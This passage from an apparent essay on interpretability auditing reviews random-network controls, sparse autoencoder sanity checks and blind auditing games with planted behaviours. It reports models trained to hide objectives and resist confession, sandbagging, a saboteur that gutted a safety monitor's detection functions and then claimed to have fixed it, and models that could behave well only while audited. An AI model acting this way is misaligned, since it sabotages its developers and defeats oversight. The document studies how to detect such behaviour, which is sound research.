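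None of these studies is about what goal a network learned, and some of their records are easier for outsiders to check than others. Several researchers kept their predictions in the project's own code repository, where the owner can rewrite the dates if the repository stays private until publication. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), a study of groups of language models, acknowledges that its time-stamped files are local records and not entries in an independent registry. Depositing the files with a public registry would let outsiders verify the dates.

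### Review after publication

Registration cannot resolve a disagreement between two studies that each followed a sensible plan. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers, from 2023 and 2024, that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper found that both were partly right, but that the results could not be compared directly because the methods differed.

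Lan and colleagues want a shared platform where researchers can post replications, criticisms and negative results at any time, with each claim linked to the experiments and assumptions it depends on. Common problems would gradually lead to guidelines, such as running a method on randomised networks or reporting cases where it fails. Much of this discussion is now scattered across forums and private messages. For example, the warning about overlapping predictors in the maze study was a comment under a blog post, so a reader who found only the first results might still believe that the fourth distance matters.

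The platform would depend on volunteers, as Lan and colleagues recognise. Its reviewers would also know the published answer before they began, so they could share the original researchers' expectations. They could rerun an analysis and try alternatives, but they could not recover attempts the researchers had abandoned and never mentioned.

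## Untrained networks as a control condition

Drug trials include a placebo because some patients improve whatever they take. An interpretability method may likewise produce a convincing explanation whatever network it examines. Researchers can check this by running the whole method on an untrained network, usually one with the same architecture and random parameters. The inputs, the tool and the scoring stay the same. If the explanations look as good as those for the trained network, neither set is evidence of anything learned in training.

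*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it ran many tests without correcting for their number. Méloux and colleagues got a similar result from BERT, an early language model, after randomizing its parameters. A probe trained on its activations could still predict, with some accuracy, whether a sentence from a film review was positive.

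A random network transforms each word in an arbitrary but consistent way, so different words still produce different activations. The probe itself can then learn that "terrible" usually appears in bad reviews.

### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this control on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the trained models and on three random versions. One had Pythia's parameters from before training. The other two had new random parameters with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and one of these kept the trained embeddings, the table that turns each token (a word or part of a word) into numbers. To check the scoring, they also fed the trained model fresh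 random noise in place of each token, which should have made its features impossible to explain.

The test used a sample of 100 features from each autoencoder. For each feature, a language model read text that activated it and wrote an explanation. A language model given only that explanation then judged whether the tokens marked in other passages activated the feature. A score of 1 is perfect, and guessing would give 0.5. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise version scored close to 0.5. The random versions did worse in the smallest models.

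A random network can score well if its features respond to a single word or symbol, because such features are easy to predict. One feature in a random version of the largest model had the explanation "Titles or nouns referring to medical professionals or maternal figures", which scored 0.897. Its examples included the Queen Mother and the "mother sauces" of French cooking, so it apparently responded to little besides the word "mother". Another responded only to the ampersand and scored 1.000. A feature in the trained model responded to parts of many surnames, including Dunham, Jolie and Colman. It is a more interesting discovery than the ampersand feature, but it is harder to predict and scored 0.900.

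Heap and colleagues therefore also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the random ones, where most features responded to only one or a few tokens. The explanation scores did not reflect this effect of training.

Defenders of sparse autoencoders made much the same point about the first version of the paper, which was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. In an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one reply attributed the result to the scoring and predicted that features from random networks would prove much worse in quality. Another noted that Anthropic had run this control on a one-layer model in 2023 and could make little sense of the random model's features beyond the single-token ones.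 When Heap and colleagues published the paper at a conference in 2026, they had changed the title and claimed only that high average scores are not enough to show that a feature reflects something learned, so the two sides now largely agree.

The scoring method has other weaknesses. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues) found that choices about how to score explanations affected the results more than the choice of autoencoder did. The marking test that Heap and colleagues mainly used was unreliable in every condition. However, Heap and colleagues also found similar scores for trained and random models with a second test, detection, which was the most stable of the four that van der Ben and colleagues examined.

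### Autoencoders with random parts

An autoencoder could also score well without having learned much itself. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this by keeping the trained language model, fixing part of the autoencoder at random values and training the rest. They fixed either the encoder, which determines when each feature is active, or the decoder, which sets the direction (the pattern of activations) that each feature represents. In a looser version, the directions could move during training but had to stay close to their random starting points.

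They report that the random versions came close to fully trained autoencoders on three measures:

- *Interpretability* (0.87 against 0.90) is the accuracy with which a language model can use a feature's description to predict when the feature is active.
- *Sparse probing* (0.69 against 0.72) is how well a single feature identifies a property of a text, such as its language.
- *Causal editing* (0.73 against 0.72) is how well changing the features alters one fact, such as the country Paris is in, while leaving others alone.

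These figures use the best random version for each measure, and the best version is not always the same one. The full results for one type of autoencoder, on the middle layer of Google's Gemma 2 model, are less even:

| | Fully trained | Random directions | Directions kept near random start | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reproduced | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
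| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No random version matches the trained autoencoder on every measure. The one that comes closest overall is also the least random, because its directions can turn by up to 37 degrees during training. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction starts out almost perpendicular to any given feature of the model, and a 37-degree turn can raise its cosine similarity to that feature from about 0 to 0.6. This version can therefore learn a lot for something meant as a placebo. But when Korznikov and colleagues limited the turn to about 18 degrees, the sparse probing score fell only to 0.64 and the causal editing score to 0.68, so most of the performance did not depend on the larger turn.

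The fully trained autoencoders were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing, across three layers in two language models. Training therefore usually helps, but often by less than one would expect if the scores measured what the autoencoder had learned.

Noise in the measures makes small gaps hard to interpret. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored one autoencoder repeatedly on the same layer of Gemma 2. For sparse probing with a single feature, two individual scores had to differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable, more than the 0.03 gap that Korznikov and colleagues report. Two other common measures fell during training, at least at some settings, so an untrained autoencoder would have scored higher on them than a trained one.

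Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial activations, for which they knew the true features. They built the activations from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each reproduced about 71 per cent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. A rare feature contributes little to the total variance, so an autoencoder can miss it and still reproduce almost as much of the variance. This matters for audits because a goal that affects behaviour only in unusual situations may well depend on rare features.

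Korznikov and colleagues use their results to criticize how researchers evaluate autoencoders, and recommend the random versions as a routine check. Some researchers have adopted it. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), on satellite data, includes 18 autoencoders with random directions alongside 90 ordinary ones. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), which studies image models, autoencoders with random directions reproduced the activations less accurately than trained ones in every setting, despite using more features.

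### A test against random copies

Méloux and colleagues turn the control into a statistical test. The analyst applies the method to the trained network and to many random copies, scores each explanation in the same way, and calculates

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies).

With 20 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 4.8 per cent. An explanation therefore passes at the usual 5 per cent threshold only if it beats every copy. If one copy does as well, the p-value rises to 2/21, or 9.5 per cent.

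They tried the test on three kinds of probe, using 20 randomized copies of the model for each. Probes for sentiment beat guessing by a wide margin in every layer of the trained BERT, but no layer passed the test. Probes for parts of speech passed only in the middle layers. The third kind predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a small Pythia model. Its randomized copies kept the trained embeddings, which already contain some geography, and the trained model's final layers still did better than the copies. This control is stricter than full randomization because it shows what the later layers add.

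The same test would be useful for the maze network, because even random filters will probably respond differently to the cheese than to the floor around it. An analyst could find channels that "track the position of the cheese" in a network that had never been trained, but that network would have no systematic tendency to move the mouse towards the cheese. When Mini and colleagues swapped activations between mazes, they counted any change in the most probable action, which a random network might also show. Counting only steps towards the new cheese position would make the comparison with random copies more informative.

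### Two explanations that both pass

Méloux and colleagues call the comparison with random networks a very low bar. They are mainly concerned that several incompatible explanations may fit the same trained network, in which case the evidence does not show which, if any, is correct.

Suppose a small network that steers a mouse contains two signals, A and B. Both come on when the cheese is to the left, and the mouse turns left if at least one is on. One analyst thinks that A causes the turn and B does nothing. The analyst disables B to check this, and the mouse still turns left every time. A colleague who thinks the opposite disables A and gets the same result. If 20 untrained copies of the network all do worse on these checks, both explanations pass the test with p = 1/21, although they contradict each other.

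The table compares what the mouse does, when the cheese is to the left, with what each explanation predicts.

| Signals left working | Does the mouse turn left? | "Only A matters" | "Only B matters" | "Either is enough" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Neither | No | No | No | No |

An analyst who sees the whole table will choose "either is enough". Nobody can fill in the whole table for a real network. The 128 channels in the maze network's middle layer alone allow 2^128 on-or-off combinations, about 3 × 10^38. Redundant pathways also exist in practice. Méloux and colleagues cite research in which disabling an apparently important component did not change the behaviour because other components did the same job.

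Even a complete table may not single out one explanation. If the analysts accept only explanations that name a single signal, "only A matters" and "only B matters" tie, because each gets one of the four rows wrong. Méloux and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify which questions an explanation must answer, what form it may take and how they will measure its errors. The data can identify an explanation only if its average error is lower than that of every other explanation of the permitted form. If several tie for the lowest error, researchers should report all of them.

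The same problem arises for claims about goals. The cheese is the only object in the maze besides the mouse, so "go to the cheese" and "go to whatever object is there" predict the same path in every ordinary maze. A maze with a second object could distinguish the two goals, but the network was not trained on such mazes, so its behaviour there might be hard to interpret.

### Assumptions that papers leave out

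The analyst who believes in A has assumed that no other signal can serve the same function. In *Position* (May 2026), Lin and Liu examined whether interpretability papers state assumptions like this one. They read ten well-known papers that use causal language, such as claims to have found the circuit behind a behaviour. None had a section setting out the assumptions its claims needed, though six discussed some of them. Five treated a good test score as support for a causal claim without saying what else had to be true, three did so in part, and two kept the score separate from the causal claim.

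Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and a single person coded them, so the counts do not show how common the problem is. Two people then independently coded 30 papers and again found no such section. But they worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, where nobody would expect to find one, and they agreed only 57 per cent of the time on how much a paper disclosed. The argument does not depend on these counts. If disabling B changes nothing, it may be that only A matters or that either A or B is enough, so researchers who report that only A matters should explain why they rule out the other possibility.

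### What blinding can and cannot do here

Blinding can stop an analyst from preferring explanation A because a supervisor expects it. If explanation B fits the data equally well, blinding can't settle which is right, but it can help reveal the tie. Analysts who all know the expected answer may all report A, and their agreement will look like confirmation. If independent analysts who don't know the expected answer split between A and B, readers learn that the choice depended on the analyst. Agreement between blind analysts is still weaker evidence than it seems, since they may share a tool or a habit that leads them all to A.

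The control with random networks also needs blinding, because an analyst who knows that a network is random will look less hard for a goal and describe what they find less generously. A blind version for the maze could use 12 networks:

1. The key holder tosses a coin for each network to decide whether it will be trained or random, and gives it a coded name. To make a random one, the key holder trains a network and then shuffles the parameters within each layer, so that their overall distribution does not give it away.
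2. A program gives the analyst each network's activations on the same mazes, but not its parameters or the mouse's moves, since an untrained mouse would be easy to recognise.
3. For each network, the analyst describes a goal or answers "none", predicts where the mouse will go in new mazes, and estimates the probability that the network is trained.
4. The key holder runs the new mazes, and a grader who does not know the key scores the predictions.

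An analyst who guesses which networks are trained has a 1.9 per cent chance of getting at least 10 of the 12 right. But an analyst may recognise a trained network because its activations look more orderly, without being able to explain what it does. The descriptions are a better test of the method. If the analyst finds a goal in five of six trained networks and four of six random ones, training has made little difference to what the method finds. The prediction scores need the same comparison, because an untrained network can also be easy to predict, for example if its mouse never moves.

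Hiding the moves also limits what the analyst can find, because interventions are informative mainly through their effect on behaviour. After the analyst submits a first set of answers, the key holder could release the intervention results and ask for a second set.

A method that passes can tell trained networks from untrained ones, but it may still be unable to tell one goal from another. Testing that requires decoy models trained without the goal in question. If two analysts both identify every trained network, but one writes "the cheese" as the goal and the other writes "any object", a grader using the key will give them the same score until someone puts a second object in the maze.

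## Blind audits of language models with planted behaviours

A method can tell trained networks from random ones and still miss the goal that matters. Measuring how often this happens requires hiding a goal or behaviour in a model and checking whether an auditor finds it. In this test, called an auditing game, a "red team" trains the model and a "blue team" tries to identify what the red team planted, without knowing in advance.

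Hubinger (2019) reported in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* that a team at OpenAI was already measuring its progress in this way. One researcher might alter an image classifier so that it labelled any picture with both dogs and cats as a rifle. A colleague would then have to work out the change with interpretability tools alone, without looking at the pictures the classifier got wrong. The team wanted tools that would catch problems reliably rather than by luck.

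Later proposals moved the game to language models and added a judge who knows what the red team did. If the red team trained a model on media from one side of politics and the auditor reported only that the model talks about politics too much, the judge would give partial credit. Another proposal uses networks that seek different objects in a maze, and the auditor has to identify each network's object. Anyone could do this by watching where the networks go, so the judge must also check that the auditor used the method under test. Most games researchers have since run let auditors study behaviour as well as internals, so a win is often weak evidence about interpretability.

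### A hidden objective and its replication

In 2025 four human teams played an auditing game in which they investigated a language model with a hidden objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) briefly describe the game and rebuild the model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that scores answers in place of human raters. Reward models have biases, and the model in the game had a planted objective to exploit them and hide that it was doing so. Anthropic later used methods from the game in its audits of new models.

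For the replication, Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on invented documents about some 50 biases of reward models. They then trained it to prefer answers that exploited these biases, leaving out five, but the model exploited those five as well. The documents had described them, but a model that had learned only the rewarded habits would not have exploited them, so this planted objective resembles a learned goal more closely than most. A last stage trained the model to conceal the objective, and automated questioning then almost never got the model to reveal it.

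Sheshadri and colleagues also examined the model with a sparse autoencoder. Among the 20 most active features, they found one that was active wherever the model exploited a bias, for example by adding a needless decimal place or recommending a film, and also on the documents that described the biases. However, the researchers already knew the objective and the list of biases. In the original Llama model, the feature responds mainly to technical and scientific text, such as chemistry terms, so a blind analyst might have labelled it "technical writing" and not investigated further. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that, without an auditing game, they cannot tell whether the feature would have led a team to the objective.

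### Three saboteurs and two decoys

Before Anthropic releases a Claude model, it audits the model for signs of misalignment. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of this audit. They started from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of Anthropic's internal work, and trained three copies to sabotage that work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code. They did not train the saboteurs to evade an audit. They also included two decoys, the starting model and a copy trained on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow.

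An automated agent called Petri put the five models through simulated situations and produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. Samuel Bowman, a co-author who does this job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. Bowman classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97 per cent for the saboteurs and below 50 per cent for the decoys.

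The chance of classifying all five models correctly by luck depends on whether Bowman knew how many saboteurs there were. If so, there were 10 ways to choose three models from five, and a guess would be right one time in 10. If not, there were 2^5 = 32 possible answers. The stated probabilities are suggestive but not conclusive evidence that Bowman did not know. An auditor who knew that there were exactly three saboteurs, and was more than 97 per cent sure of each of three models, would have less than 9 percentage points of suspicion left for the other two combined. Treutlein and colleagues say only "less than 50%" for the decoys, and mention warning signs that a real audit would have followed up.

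Luck is an unlikely explanation because the transcripts contained blatant evidence. When a user asked one sabotaging model to repair a crashing safety monitor, it made the monitor's detection functions return nothing and reported that it had fixed the problem. Another wrote in its private reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic.

The automated agent on its own flagged only one of the three saboteurs. It nearly always detected the sabotage when scoring individual transcripts, but lost the evidence when it combined thousands of scores into averages and a summary. If 995 of a model's 1,000 transcripts score 2 out of 10 for misbehaviour and the other five score 10, the average is 2.04, which is easy to overlook. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

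The choice of decoys made the game harder because both misbehaved more often than the public version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. If they had behaved as well as that version, the average scores alone would have been enough to identify all three saboteurs. But a rule that flagged every model scoring worse than the public version would also have flagged both decoys, and a test without them would not have revealed those false alarms.

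Unlike Houston's examiners, Bowman knew that this was a test, and so had reason to search harder than in an audit where sabotage seemed unlikely. The evidence came from what the models did and wrote, including their private reasoning, and not from their activations. The result therefore supports Anthropic's behavioural audit in an easy case and leaves its interpretability tools untested. The case was easy partly because the saboteurs also sabotaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave Petri more chances to catch them. Treutlein and colleagues warn that a model would be much harder to catch if its sabotage looked like honest mistakes, or if it recognised an audit and behaved well until the audit was over.

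### Hints, and a game with mixed results

In *Who's the Evil Twin?*, Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025) gave auditors pairs of similar models, one of them compromised. In one round, the compromised model was an image classifier that labelled any picture with a small red triangle in the corner as a truck. A method that traces which pixels influence each model's output picked the compromised one in 11 of 15 pairs, a score that coin tosses would match or beat 6 per cent of the time. Comparing the models' internal features identified it in 9 of 15, which coin tosses would match or beat 30 per cent of the time. The best method, which measures how badly tiny deliberate changes to a picture disrupt each model's classifications, was right for 82 per cent of pairs. With a hint that pointed to the truck category, it was right every time but still could not reconstruct the triangle that triggered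 the wrong label.

Hints mattered more for language models. One compromised model confidently described cures for incurable diseases. At the red team's suggestion, the auditors asked both models for stories about a person with cancer. They noticed that one model's stories tended to end happily, but did not work out what it had learned. They also found that this model had extra layers of the kind that a common fine-tuning method adds. They could therefore tell which model had been altered without understanding its behaviour, much as Houston's firearms examiner recognised the gun from the reference collection.

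A hint partly unblinds the auditor, so a success with a hint is weaker evidence for the method than a success without one. If the key holder releases hints one at a time, as in sequential unmasking, the number an auditor needs indicates how much someone must already suspect for the method to work.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* describes a game in which auditors looked for sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability on a test. The red team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions while the others served as decoys. Either kind could have harmless oddities, such as switching languages, so odd behaviour did not prove that a model was sandbagging. The auditors, called the blue team, had to say which models were sandbagging and on which tests, and they had mixed success.

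Methods that relied on the models' outputs had very little success. Probes on the activations were more promising, but they later raised false alarms. The blue team could restore a sandbagger's full performance on a test by training it further on a single correct example from that test. But the same training improved the decoys, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

### AuditBench

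Human auditors are scarce, and they can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with an AI agent that starts each run with no memory of earlier ones, so the same audit could be repeated with different tools.

The researchers planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. Some appear in most conversations, such as flattering the user. Others appear only in particular circumstances, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or always praising people who say they work at Anthropic. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents that described the behaviour. They then used one of two methods to train the model not to admit to the behaviour, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. They confirmed that every model showed its behaviour more strongly than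 the original Llama did.

The agent could chat with the model in all 13 set-ups, and in 12 of them it also had an extra tool. It investigated each model 16 times with each set-up, for a total of 11,648 runs. At the end of each run it submitted up to ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour.

| What the agent had besides chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
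|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries of a Petri audit | 30.9% |
| A version of the model steered towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Many prompts with the start of the model's answer filled in | 51.6% |
| Many messages that the model wrote in the role of a user | 53.2% |
| Many continuations of plain text, outside any conversation | 58.0% |

The project's March 2026 summary gives a slightly higher figure for chat alone, about 37 per cent, and also puts the best tools above 50 per cent. In each of the three successful tools, a helper model writes a wide variety of prompts and returns all the responses to the agent. None of the three uses the internals of the model being audited.

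Tools that read or alter activations helped mainly with the easier models. When the researchers had planted the behaviour with documents and used the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. When they had used the stronger training against confession instead, the tools lowered the rate by 3 to 4 percentage points. On the hardest models, which had learned the behaviour from example conversations and received the stronger training, no tool of any kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

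Sparse autoencoders did little good overall, but Sheshadri and colleagues highlight one success. The agent discovered a model's hostility to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance and regulation. However, this model was among the 12 on which the researchers had developed and adjusted their tools. Because the people who built the blind agent's tools were not blind themselves, the result is weaker evidence than it would be on a model they had set aside. Their other example, a model that praised Anthropic's staff, avoids this problem because it was not among the 12. The agent discovered that behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had planted it. When the agent made this model write a user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

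The scoring is lenient. The agent is not penalised for nine wrong guesses. Every model has a planted behaviour, so the test cannot measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a model without one. An agent that reported ten alarming things about every model could score well and still be useless in practice. The score also depends on the agent not knowing the possible answers. Picking ten of the 14 behaviours at random would succeed 71 per cent of the time, more often than the agent did with its best tool. The list of behaviours is now public, and future agents may well have read it during training.

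### Why good evidence did not help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent, by asking a language model whether a tool's output contained enough information to identify the planted behaviour. Several tools did well on this test but hardly helped the agent, so the researchers looked through the agent's runs to find out why.

The agent often underused its tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, it never used it. When it could write the start of the model's answer, it tended to choose words that the model would probably have written anyway. This is why a helper model that writes many varied prompts helped so much.

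Other tools distracted the agent. Models steered towards honesty often produced false confessions, which the agent then pursued. Petri's default situations mostly concern sabotage and similar dangers, so an agent that read Petri's summaries looked for self-preservation, which it almost never considered otherwise. It also asked the model about a third as many questions of its own. With the summaries, it found a model's concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 of 64 without them. An earlier examiner's report can evidently sway an AI agent, as it seems to have swayed the firearms examiners in the European study.

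The third difficulty was thinking of the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only gave the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder returned a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This is a clear clue to someone who already knows the behaviour, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code. Similarly, Petri's summaries plainly described a model that grew increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the agent mistook this for flattery.

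These failures partly reflect a weak agent. It ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one might have made better use of the same clues. But the test without the agent was also too easy. A judge that compares a tool's output with the known answer only has to recognise a connection, whereas an auditor has to choose among everything the output might mean. A judge that knows the answer can find clues in a list of features, much as the FBI's examiner found details in a blurred print after seeing them in Mayfield's clear one. Part of the gap between the results with and without the agent therefore arises because only the test with the agent was blinded. Passing an unblinded test alone does not show that a tool can help an auditor.

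### Scoring by prediction

*AuditBench* needs a judge to decide whether a description is close enough to the planted behaviour. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, avoid this judgement by asking an AI agent to predict the model's decisions. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the facts. The agent saw ten of a model's decisions and wrote down a rule, which a second language model applied to 90 new cases. The score is the share of those 90 decisions predicted correctly.

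The researchers also trained a third of the models to explain their decisions truthfully, a third to give a false explanation based on irrelevant facts, and a third to give no explanation. In an ordinary auditing game, an internal tool may appear useful when the auditor could have learned the same thing by asking the model. Varying the explanations separates what the tool adds from what the auditor could learn by asking.

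| What the agent had besides ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |

Asking the model works best when it is truthful and backfires when it is not. Gradient methods such as relevance patching estimate how strongly each part of the input affects the decision. They were the only internal tools that helped consistently, typically by 3 to 5 percentage points. Zhong and colleagues found that the scores from most other tools depended largely on which fact the model was reading, regardless of whether it used that fact. For example, finding "colour" in the activations of a model that is reading a description of a red car is weak evidence that colour affects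 its decision.

A simple program with no access to the model's internals scored between 76 and 79 per cent, nearly as high as the best internal tool. It used only the prior knowledge that the rule was a decision tree, and took a vote among trees that fitted the ten decisions. The researchers also had an AI agent spend about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve on relevance patching, but it gained only one or two points.

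Prediction accuracy can understate how much a tool helps an agent, because the agent can understand a rule and still apply it badly. When no explanation was available, relevance patching improved the agent's identification of the relevant facts by 16.8 points on a scale of 100 but improved its predictions by only 4.7 points, mainly because the exact thresholds in a rule are hard to recover from ten examples. For the most complicated rules, every method scored about 60 per cent or less.

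### Behaviours that nobody planted

In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues applied the same idea to behaviour that nobody had planted. They ran language models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and had an AI investigator look for surprising responses. The investigator then edited each prompt in several ways and measured how often the behaviour recurred.

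Google's Gemma 3 misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. The code defined a function with two inputs named "max" and "min", but did not use them as a maximum and a minimum. When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake once in 30 attempts. Nobody had planted this behaviour, so there was no answer key, but the experiment measured the answer to a narrower question, whether a particular edit would change the behaviour.

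The researchers put such questions to a second AI agent, which saw the conversation and the proposed edit but not the result. The wrong answers were plausible because they came from edits that the investigator had thought worth trying but that made little difference. The agent could also consult one of three tools that read activations: a sparse autoencoder, the tool by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues that turns activations into sentences, or an "activation oracle", a model trained to answer questions about activations. None of the tools improved its predictions. The result was the same with agents from three companies, and after another AI system had spent a night looking for better ways to use the tools.

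The tools changed the agent's answers, but they misled it about as much as they helped. Their outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected the two. For edits that changed the behaviour, the tool that writes sentences stated the cause in only 0.6 per cent of cases.

Karvonen and colleagues think this explains why similar tools do better on planted behaviours. If researchers train a model to keep a secret word, the word may show up in its activations even though it appears nowhere in the conversation. An auditor only has to notice that the word does not belong, without understanding what it does. In Gemma's case, "max" and "min" were already in the prompt, so the auditor had to work out that they caused the mistake.

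They also reconsidered four published cases in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool had suggested an explanation for a model's behaviour. In one, a model replied in Russian to an English prompt because its training data paired translated questions with untranslated answers. In all four cases, Claude Opus could guess the explanation from a description of the behaviour alone. The tool may still help an investigator choose among several guesses, but these cases do not show that it finds explanations an outsider would miss.

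The negative result has limits. Some edits may have effects that nobody could predict without trying them, so there may have been less room for improvement than the scores suggest. The researchers also barred tools that change activations, because using one would have come close to running the experiment. They kept only behaviours with a clear cause in the prompt, and a goal that influences a model across thousands of different prompts might leave clearer traces than a misread variable name does.

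### From planted behaviours to learned goals

Planting a behaviour probably makes some parts of an audit easier. A short, narrow course of training changes a small part of what a network represents, and *AuditBench* acknowledges that this may make its models easier to audit than ones whose faults emerged more diffusely. Zhong and colleagues argue roughly that a tool which fails on planted behaviours will also fail on goals that arise in ordinary training, though this may not always hold.

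But planting a behaviour can also make an audit harder. *AuditBench* trained its models not to confess, whereas a model with an ordinary proxy goal may have had no such training and may show the goal to anyone who tests it in the right situation. The maze network, for example, does not hide where it is going. The AI Security Institute also suggests that a real sandbagger would probably have to reason about when to underperform, which might make it easier to catch than the models in its game.

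Detection rates depend heavily on how the behaviour was planted. Averaged over all the tools, audits in *AuditBench* found the same 14 behaviours in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest. Nobody knows which group a naturally learned goal would resemble, or whether its detection rate would even fall between these two. A success rate from one kind of planted model is therefore a poor estimate of the rate for models with naturally learned goals. Comparisons between tools are not much more reliable, because internal methods looked better than behavioural ones in the sandbagging game and worse in *AuditBench*.

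Most of the planted behaviours are habits rather than goals. A model can flatter every user without pursuing a goal. The replicated model from the 2025 game comes closer to having one, since it exploited biases that its training had not rewarded it for exploiting. It would be sensible to require a test for this kind of behaviour in any model that is supposed to have a planted goal.

The maze network suggests why natural goals may be hard to identify with current tools. Every image it receives includes the top-right corner, so activations that represent the corner would not stand out the way those for a secret word would. An auditor would have to show that the network uses the corner to choose its moves, not just that it represents the corner. The tools failed to establish this kind of causal link for Gemma's variable names.

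Researchers could build a test between the two extremes by copying how Langosco and colleagues trained that network, which they rewarded for reaching the cheese and gave no examples of corner-seeking. A red team could train a language model with a reward that has a known flaw, without telling or showing the model how to exploit it. The flaw would make a particular proxy goal likely but not certain, so the key holder would have to measure the model's behaviour in new situations and keep the results secret. Auditors would then predict those results, as in *Pando*. Some of these models would not learn the proxy goal, and they would make better decoys than any a red team could design, because they would have had the same kind of training as the rest.

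## Which practices fit an interpretability audit, and what each costs

An audit team can adopt most of these practices one at a time. The resources required range from an afternoon's work to two permanent salaries. In the table, "expectation" means that an analyst expects a particular answer, "selection" means that an analyst tries many analyses and keeps the best, and "empty explanation" means that a method gives a plausible account of any network. M marks a requirement that somebody has measured, with the field in brackets, and E marks an estimate.

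| Practice | What it hides, and from whom | Problem | What it needs | People and computing | Delay and lost discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated predictions | Nothing, since no results exist yet | Selection | A registry and a scoring rule | 8 hours to write (E); 1 to 7 hours to check (M, trials) | A day (E); few losses if exploration stays open (E) |
| Sequential unmasking | Training set-up and suspected goal, from the analyst, for a time | Expectation | A case manager | 8 hours (E) | Two days (E); ideas that depend on context come later (E) |
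| Coded files | Which network or condition is which, from the analyst | Expectation | A colleague to do the coding | 4 hours (E) | Hours (E); useful clues in names and notes (E) |
| Blind grading | Analyst and method, from the grader | The grader's expectation | A second person | 8 hours (E) | A day (E); none (E) |
| Closed test set or disguised labels | Results, from the analyst | Expectation, selection | A program that runs the tests | 20 hours of programming (E) | A week (E); faults inside the closed set (E) |
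| Untrained copies | Which network is trained, from the analyst | Empty explanation | Randomised copies | 20 more runs of the method (E) | Days (E); none (E) |
| Planted models and decoys | Which models have a planted goal, and what it is, from the analyst | Expectation, empty explanation | A red team and a key holder | 2 hours for a light audit of five models (M, AI); about $20,000 a model for a thorough one (E) | Weeks (E); whatever the analysts would have found in real models (E) |
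| Unannounced tests | The fact that it is a test, from the auditor | Extra care under test | Case managers and a steady queue | Two full-time staff (E); $30,000 a year in supplies (M, forensics) | Almost six months for one fake signal (M, physics) |

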